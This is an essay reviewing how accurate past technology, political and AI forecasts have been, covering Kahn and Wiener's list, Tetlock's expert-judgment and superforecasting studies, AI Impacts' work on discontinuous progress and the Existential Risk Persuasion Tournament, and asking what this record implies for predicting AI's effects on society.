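In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the year 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the list. Eight experts rated each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst), according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). About 45% of the predictions passed, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay". The experts gave some of their best ratings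 to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of such estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. One reason is that they gave odds of up to five to one on a separate list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought anything on the main list more than 83% likely. On a milder reading, they thought each innovation 65–90% likely, which was still too high.

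On the squared-gap score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gave every item on the list a 90% chance would have averaged 0.45, and a sceptic who gave every item 10% would have averaged 0.37. Both would have done worse than someone who claimed no knowledge and gave every item 50%, which would have averaged 0.25. Many of the predictions sounded outlandish in 1967, but nearly half came true.

### What counts as a hit

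Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time. Yet Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found an average accuracy of 76% for forecasts that looked at least 20 years ahead. They collected 81 statements about the weapons of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer, and ten senior Army scientists scored each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1.

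Different definitions of success probably explain much of the gap. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. If someone in 2000 predicted a technology for 2020, it had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by the predicted year, so they would have counted an arrival in 2008 as a success, while Fye and colleagues would not. The difference matters because Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it.

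Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways too. They dropped statements that were too vague to assess, and counted a forecast as correct if the system had been fully tested, even if no army had adopted it. They did not count technologies that forecasters had failed to foresee, which they call a profound limitation of their study. They also deleted qualifiers, so "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". Some of the sources had discussed their uncertainty at length, so the 76% hit rate includes tentative forecasts as well as confident ones.

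In both reviews of long-range forecasts, predictions about information technology were the most accurate. Forecasts in Kott and Perconti's review averaged 87% accuracy for sensing, computing and communications, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kahn and Wiener were right about 80% of the time on computers and communication and less than half the time on other subjects. AI is an information technology, but most of the dispute about intermediate outcomes concerns its effects on jobs, states and laws. The forecasts in these samples resemble questions about those effects less than they resemble questions about what AI will be able to do.

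The largest collection of forecasts comes from a 2012 report that Carie Mullins wrote for the US Defense Department, summarised in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify the outcomes of 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and people who extrapolated numerical trends were best at predicting when.

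Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the comparison with random guessing unconvincing. If a question has three fixed answers, a random guesser is right a third of the time. A free-form prediction about the future of robots has no fixed list of alternatives, so it is unclear how often a random guesser would be right.

Muehlhauser also found many forecasts too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and few studies included a plan to check the results. Muehlhauser had found no evaluation of varied forecasts at ten years or more that avoided all these problems. Because vague forecasts can't be scored, the published hit rates leave out the vaguest forecasters.

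### The dispute over futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought seriously about the future but were not famous for being right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored those that looked at least 30 years ahead. It rated a prediction "difficult" if it went beyond existing trends or was oddly detailed.

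| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

These percentages leave out ambiguous cases. Counting the ambiguous cases as misses would lower the first column to 35%, 40% and 28%. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. Clarke wrongly expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

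The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict after reviewing people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu gave Ray Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and found Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt mostly too vague to score. In Luu's view, the poor forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew little about and never seriously examined their past mistakes, while the better ones knew their field deeply. Luu picked the better forecasters from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right every time, mainly because he chose his questions carefully, making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

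Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely. Admirers quote 86%, from a count of 127 correct predictions out of 147. Luu scored the predictions in a Wikipedia list that an article had cited in support of the 86%, and got 7%. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true. By Karnofsky's account, a later review of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 found 52% flatly false. These figures cover different sets of statements, but 86% and 7% are too far apart to trust a hit rate without knowing who did the scoring.

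Karnofsky and Luu disagree more about past forecasters' skill than about their confidence. Karnofsky accepts that they were overconfident, but thinks being right 40–50% of the time on interesting questions is respectable. On that view, a prediction that AI will transform the world deserves attention even if it has only a 50% chance of being right. This is a reason to prepare for extreme outcomes without treating them as the only plausible ones.

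### AI predictions before 2020

Armstrong and colleagues also examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, and expertise made no visible difference. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and this held equally for predictions that had already failed and for the rest. If people in 1960 and in 2010 both say "in about 20 years", they are probably relying more on habit than on evidence.

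Research on expert judgement suggests why. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and badly on unique problems where feedback takes decades. Predicting human-level AI was the second kind of problem.

Well-known failed predictions often sound more confident when retold than they did as first written, so the original wording matters. Two that predicted too much and two that predicted too little illustrate this.

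The 1955 Dartmouth proposal, by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, called for ten people to spend two months on making machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The four thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong, and the problems were far harder than the proposal implied. But the proposal predicted only an advance on at least one problem that summer, not a thinking machine. About 70 years later, computers can do much of what it listed.

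In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". This precise prediction was wrong. Luu points out that the starting figure was too high, since the gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

**Hubert Dreyfus on the limits of computers (1965).** Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, argued that AI researchers would be disappointed because machines could not handle ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues consider much of this astonishingly prescient. But when Dreyfus asked what could be done next, his answer was "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent." Digital computers have since mastered chess and ordinary language. Dreyfus later said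 he never claimed AI was impossible, which is hard to reconcile with that sentence.

**The ceiling on superconductors (1957).** Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts that physicists took a new and successful theory to rule out superconductivity at temperatures more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. The claim is attributed to physicists generally rather than to one person, but it is instructive because it rested on a theory that won its developers a Nobel Prize.

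Dreyfus and the physicists had good explanations of why existing methods would fail, but they assumed nobody would find others. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on its author's reading rather than a count of predictions, describes a similar pattern in which educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect things too soon. According to the post, neither group has been very good at predicting the social consequences.

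### How often technologies jump

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend far larger than its past rate of change would predict. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research project AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2020), looked for such jumps in the history of technology to see how likely one is in AI. The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress, and arrives 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke from a well-established trend.

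In a study of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps.

Nuclear weapons caused one of these jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. That took about 11 more doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Grace lists several possible reasons for it, including a newly discovered source of energy, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material to work. It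 isn't clear that the bombs made explosions cheaper, so there may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar.

Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop. The first plane to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to some 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Speed and range had both improved step by step, so the flight is a real example of the mechanism behind the threshold argument about AI. Grace suggests that somebody watching the underlying trends could have predicted a later jump of the same kind, when missiles first gained enough range to cross the ocean.

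### What base rate follows

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past, and it can depend heavily on whether a forecaster counts years or records. One study found that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which implies a chance of about 1% per decade for a given trend. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If an AI measure sets five new records a year, and each has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one over a decade is about 50%. That figure is surely too high, since records that come so often tend to be small steps.

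The choice of trends adds to the uncertainty. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps and, Discover reported, offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers therefore treat their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. But they studied some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them. Jumps were also more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, against 0.7 for everything else.

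How surprising a development looks depends on the growth curve the forecaster expected. In 1858 the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. A forecaster who already expects AI progress to accelerate will see fewer surprises.

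Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018.

This is weaker evidence for gradual social change than it looks, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress and AI improves very fast. METR estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months. A moderate jump is at least ten years of progress at once, which at that rate means 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase in task length. An ordinary year of progress is an eightfold increase, so AI could remake society within a few years without making a jump that the study would have recorded.

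### Steady growth that forecasters missed

People who expect moderate change can be badly wrong even when progress has no sudden jumps. Something that doubles every two years grows about 1,000-fold in 20 years. A forecaster who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every two years will predict only 11-fold growth. Albright thinks the predictions about computers succeeded because rising capability and falling cost were already visible in 1967, and advises forecasters to look for similar trends.

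A trend can also end, or never have been exponential. Kurzweil applied the exponential growth of computing to life expectancy, which had been rising roughly in a straight line. Luu adds that Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow at an ever faster rate, even though engineers in the industry already knew that its recent pace could not last. According to New Space Economy, Americans making long-term energy forecasts between 1950 and 1980 also often failed to allow for surprises, such as the efficiency gains that followed the 1970s oil embargoes.

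Growth rates can change abruptly. Grace found sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The temperature record for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, a sudden advance is a reason to expect progress to stay fast.

### Whether AI belongs to any reference class

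A reference class is a group of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one. AI could belong to several. One is technological trends, in which large jumps are rare, and another is earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI, which usually ended in disappointment. The economist Robin Hanson used a third, a series of transformations such as the rise of farming and industry, to argue that another enormous acceleration is due.

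Armstrong and colleagues note that forecasters rarely justify grouping events such as the start of farming and industrialisation into a single pattern. To test a pattern, Armstrong and colleagues imagine that history had gone slightly differently. A different climate could have delayed farming, and Europe without its coal might have industrialised much later. If the dates could easily have been different, a formula fitted to them is a poor guide to when the next such event will happen. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does better on this test because it continued through several changes of technology.

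Even a well-chosen reference class can mislead. The Dartmouth scientists had a long record of solving hard problems with simple models, and they assumed that this approach would also work for language. Dreyfus observed that early success in AI led to grand claims and then to disappointment, and he correctly predicted that this would happen again. Someone who expected the same pattern in 2020 would have failed to predict the rise of language models.

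Some people object that AI belongs to none of these classes because, unlike ships and bombs, it can help design its successor. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed arguments that AGI is different from other technologies and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The review came out before AI was doing a substantial share of AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, considerably strengthens the objection.

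If AI is unique, the rarity of past jumps is poor evidence against an extreme outcome. But this objection also removes support from extreme forecasts, including Hanson's, so they must rely on arguments about research feedback whose key quantities nobody has measured well. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that people can reach by sustained effort from those that need a new idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. They argue that if human-level AI needs new ideas, any predicted date for it should have much wider error bars.

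The objection also applies only to AI as a technology. Forecasts about AI still come from people working on an unfamiliar problem with little feedback, just as Kahn and Wiener were. Karnofsky replies that today's AI forecasters work much harder than past futurists did, with surveys of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and training in calibration. These are good reasons to hope for better forecasts, but Karnofsky is guessing that they will be better. Until forecasters show they can do better, the record is a reason to distrust anyone who is 95% sure of what AI will have done to society in 20 years, whether they expect an extreme outcome or an intermediate one.

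## What forecasting tournaments found about confident and graded predictions

Old predictions about technology seldom came with probabilities, so they are little help in judging how sure a forecaster should be. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting better evidence. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics, asked them how likely various events were, and by 2003 had 82,361 forecasts. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) summarise the resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*.

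The experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the examples of a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Each question therefore produced three probabilities, which is probably why Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count only about 28,000 predictions.

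Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that assigns each of three possible outcomes a one-third probability. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, barely beat the chimpanzee. They did no better in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than either group, so some knowledge did help. According to Gardner and Tetlock, more knowledge stopped helping at about the level of someone who reads a good news magazine attentively.

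### When the experts were sure

About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not, according to a book review in the Iowa City Public Library's catalogue entry for *Superforecasting*.

The experts were overconfident, but their confident forecasts were still informative. Events they considered nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and events they considered certain happened 73% of the time. The right correction for "impossible" was to raise it to 15%, well below a third or a half. If a forecaster with the same bias gave intermediate AI outcomes a 1% chance, this correction would raise that to 15% and leave 85% for the extremes. Nobody has measured whether AI forecasters have this bias to the same degree.

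The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock's study made experts look worse than they are because it left out questions they would consider dumb, the ones on which their field has reached a solid consensus. He concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not necessarily in general. The future of AI is a controversial question, so his objection does little to defend confident AI forecasters.

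### Hedgehogs, foxes and the status quo

Forecasters' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while their political views, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied a favourite theory to every subject and were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, said "however" more often than "moreover", and were willing to answer "maybe".

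Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, who did worse than chance. Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required given their earlier statements, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Simple statistical rules were hard to beat. The average expert did slightly worse than the simplest ones, which predicted that the recent past would continue. Gardner and Tetlock write that foxes sometimes beat these rules by a small margin, while Tschoegl and Armstrong write that neither group beat them. More elaborate statistical models outperformed everybody.

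Tetlock's data seem to bear directly on whether forecasters neglect the middle, because the middle option was often the status quo. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a set of chapter notes for investors on Tetlock's book of the same name, reports that experts generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Hedgehogs made this mistake more than foxes did. Extreme optimists expected too much change for the better, and extreme pessimists too much for the worse. LeCompte gives no figures for the size of the error.

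The middle option in these questions usually meant that little would change. For AI, that is a stall, which is one of the two extremes, while an intermediate outcome involves a great deal of change. If the finding carries over to AI at all, it is a reason to give more probability to a stall rather than to intermediate outcomes. Tetlock's outer options were also mild. Growth above 3.25% is a good year for a rich country, and an economy could have many such years without AI transforming it.

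The hedgehogs who erred also mostly leaned towards either improvement or decline. Their predictions were all-or-nothing in that they treated one outcome as nearly certain. The study is much weaker evidence about people who split their probability between two opposite extremes.

Hedgehogs were more useful in groups. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs and was roughly as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the wildest errors cancelled out. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that clients consulted several forecasters to learn how widely opinions ranged. As a rule of thumb, Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then using both the average and the spread of their forecasts. So someone who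 is sure of an extreme AI future may improve a group's forecast even if their own forecast is a poor guide.

The public hears from hedgehogs more often than their accuracy warrants. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock imagined a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. He thought the producer would obviously choose the one who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years over the one who describes forces on both sides and thinks things will probably stay the same.

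### What made forecasters more accurate

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, how fast China's economy would grow in a given quarter, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

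The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of online training in using base rates, avoiding common biases and extrapolating trends. Every year it labelled the top 2% "superforecasters". They generally stayed ahead the following year, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their success had been luck.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, reports forecasters' average squared-gap scores. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.189, trained people in teams 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093.

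In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II* (2015), Tetlock named four main causes of the project's accuracy: recruiting the right people, letting them interact, training them, and using an algorithm that made the group's combined forecasts more extreme. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports gains of 8–12% from training and 25–40% from selecting superforecasters, both on short-range questions.

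Superforecasters resembled foxes. They were reasonably good with numbers and knew a fair amount about foreign affairs, but were not necessarily specialists. They approached each problem afresh instead of applying one framework to all of them.

### What precision is worth

Expressing a probability in words can mislead readers, though many analysts prefer words because they think a precise number for a political event is false precision. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good.

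Friedman and colleagues tested how much information such vagueness loses. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project on 380 yes-or-no questions, replaced each probability with the midpoint of the range it fell in, and scored the forecasts again. With two ranges, everything below 50% became 25% and everything above it became 75%, so each forecast told a reader about as much as "we judge that this will happen" does. Three ranges correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases such as "unlikely" and "even chance".

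The table shows how much worse the average score became, with the median change in brackets.

| Rounded to | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equal ranges | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40% (10%) |
| Three equal ranges | 5.9% (3.6%) | 18% (11%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two equal ranges | 15% (9.9%) | 49% (30%) | 562% (142%) |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the 2% up to 25% raises the penalty to 0.0625, which is about 156 times as large but still well below the 0.25 penalty for saying 50%.

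Results for very low and very high probabilities matter most to the dispute over whether intermediate AI outcomes are unlikely or nearly impossible. Friedman and colleagues separately examined forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding them to roughly 7% or 93%. This made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median got slightly better. On the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the whole group's forecasts, by 7.5% at the median.

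The difference between a 1% and a 7% forecast was usually informative when it came from a superforecaster, but an ordinary forecaster's extra confidence improved accuracy little or reduced it. A 2% estimate for intermediate AI outcomes should be taken at face value only if the forecaster has shown that events they give a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Nobody has such a record for predictions about the state of society decades ahead.

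People can improve at making precise forecasts. After accounting for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that training, teamwork and the number of questions answered predicted who gained from precision, while education, skill with numbers and a self-assessed score for thinking like a fox did not. The link with the number of questions may be partly statistical, since a small benefit is easier to detect in someone who has answered many.

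### Why an average can be too cautious

The evidence so far favours caution for most individuals, but the Good Judgment Project won its tournament partly by making its forecasts more confident. According to Friedman and colleagues, it pooled many people's probabilities, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step forecasters call extremising.

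The reason is that people often know different things. Suppose half of all governments in a certain position fall within a year, and three analysts estimate the chance that one of them will. Each analyst has a separate piece of evidence, unrelated to the others, that is 7/3 times as likely to turn up if the government is going to fall. Each correctly estimates 70%, so their average is also 70%. But someone who had all three pieces would multiply the three ratios, giving odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance.

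If all three analysts had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the group's forecast should also be 70%. Tetlock accordingly said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that a group's forecast should be pushed toward certainty in proportion to the diversity of the forecasters' viewpoints.

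Averaged forecasts are also too cautious because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence justifies 98%, a forecaster can be too high by at most two points but too low by as many as 98, so random errors lower the average.

Pushing an average away from 50% only roughly substitutes for combining the evidence, and it can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose governments of this kind fall only 10% of the time, and each analyst, again with separate evidence, says 30%. Extremising would move the average below 30%. But each analyst has found reason to triple the base rate, and their combined evidence supports about 86%. Tetlock and colleagues describe a more careful method, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, which starts from a prior belief, such as the base rate, and uses how far each person has moved from it.

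Extremising makes probabilities more extreme, but it does not favour extreme outcomes. Suppose AI progress stalling, AI having an intermediate effect and AI remaking civilisation start out equally likely, and two forecasters with independent evidence each give them 25%, 50% and 25%. Combining their evidence gives about 17%, 67% and 17%. The intermediate outcome becomes more likely because both forecasters found evidence for it. If both had found evidence against it, the same calculation would have lowered its probability.

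This method is harder to justify for AI than for the tournament's questions, because people who forecast AI tend to read the same benchmark results and company announcements. When many of them agree, they may have far fewer separate reasons than there are forecasters.

### Forecasts scored 25 years later

Tetlock also asked a few long-range questions, mostly as a sideline to the main study. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 states or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues could score the last of the 25-year forecasts in 2022. Within 25 years of the forecasts, 12% of the nuclear possibilities and 23% of the border changes had happened.

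The table combines all three time spans. A forecaster counts as a specialist only for the subject that they had worked on.

| | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared-gap score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that failed | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that came true | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

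The nuclear specialists did better than a rule that gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The border specialists had no advantage over anyone else, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast over time as errors about nuclear questions.

Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders change. If so, long-range forecasts of what AI can do may be more trustworthy than forecasts of how it will affect states and laws. The same division appeared in the record of technological predictions.

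The results also only partly fit the finding that experts expect too much change. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but on average they underestimated border changes, and this underestimate was clear over the first five years.

People also found it hard to add up risk over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the yearly risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening in 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little. Someone forecasting AI who makes this mistake might give a 10% chance that civilisation is remade by 2031 and only 15% by 2051, which leaves too much probability for intermediate outcomes.

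Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy most for 25-year forecasts. The Regularized Bayesian Aggregator was the best way to combine forecasts over 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better over 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that 25-year forecasts differed mostly because of random error rather than differences in what people knew. This is another reason to be wary of pushing a group's average towards 0 or 1 when forecasting distant AI dates.

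The 1997 group also estimated the risk that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists put it at 5% within ten years and everyone else put it at 13%, so the specialists scored better when no nuclear war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for a hypothetical nuclear war before 2007. Averaged over the 10- and 25-year questions, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the danger correctly or were lucky. Similarly, someone who predicted every year that AI would not cause a catastrophe could build up an excellent record, but it would be poor evidence of how large the danger had been.

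Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The groups were small, and people spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10% and round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. A zero could mean that the forecaster thought the event had a 4% chance or no chance at all, and that difference is much of what people disagree about when they dismiss intermediate outcomes.

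### How far the results carry over to AI

The tournaments with the most data had the shortest horizons. Members of the Good Judgment Project made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The 25-year study covered a much longer period, but its designers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, with base rates between 5% and 25%. AI differs from those subjects because it changes quickly and superintelligence has no base rate.

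Tetlock's forecasters lost to simple rules such as predicting more of the same, but this result is also hard to apply to AI. For an election or a border, more of the same usually means no change. For AI, it could mean either that models will stay as able as they are today or that they will keep improving at today's rate, and Tetlock's result doesn't help anyone choose between the two. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR estimates, the task lengths they predict differ by a factor of eight after one year and about 500 after three.

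The largest gap is that these studies tested graded beliefs far more than graded outcomes. The precision study and the forecasts about bombs and borders used only yes-or-no questions, which have no intermediate outcome to neglect. Someone who believed that AI would bring either utopia or extinction could have answered all 380 questions in the precision study well, as long as they knew enough about topics such as Russian elections and the Chinese economy. The three-way questions in *Expert Political Judgment* did have a middle option, but it usually meant little change.

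The evidence is therefore strong against giving intermediate outcomes zero probability, but much weaker on whether they deserve 5% or 50%. To test this, a tournament would have to ask forecasters for probabilities on several ordered levels of AI's effect on society, at dates a few years apart, and include enough unrelated questions to make their scores reliable.

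## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2022, researchers have asked several groups of forecasters what will happen in AI by specific dates, many of which have now passed. Nearly all the questions that can be scored so far are about what AI can do or how much money it earns, and few are about its effects on society.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, in which the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

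By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved on four measures.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
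| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the experts would have given this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. But all four results depended on better language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. On a typical question, the experts gave the actual result about three times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a real but modest advantage.

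The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. Raising every technology forecast because the AI forecasts were too low would have made the climate forecasts worse.

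Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions chosen, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

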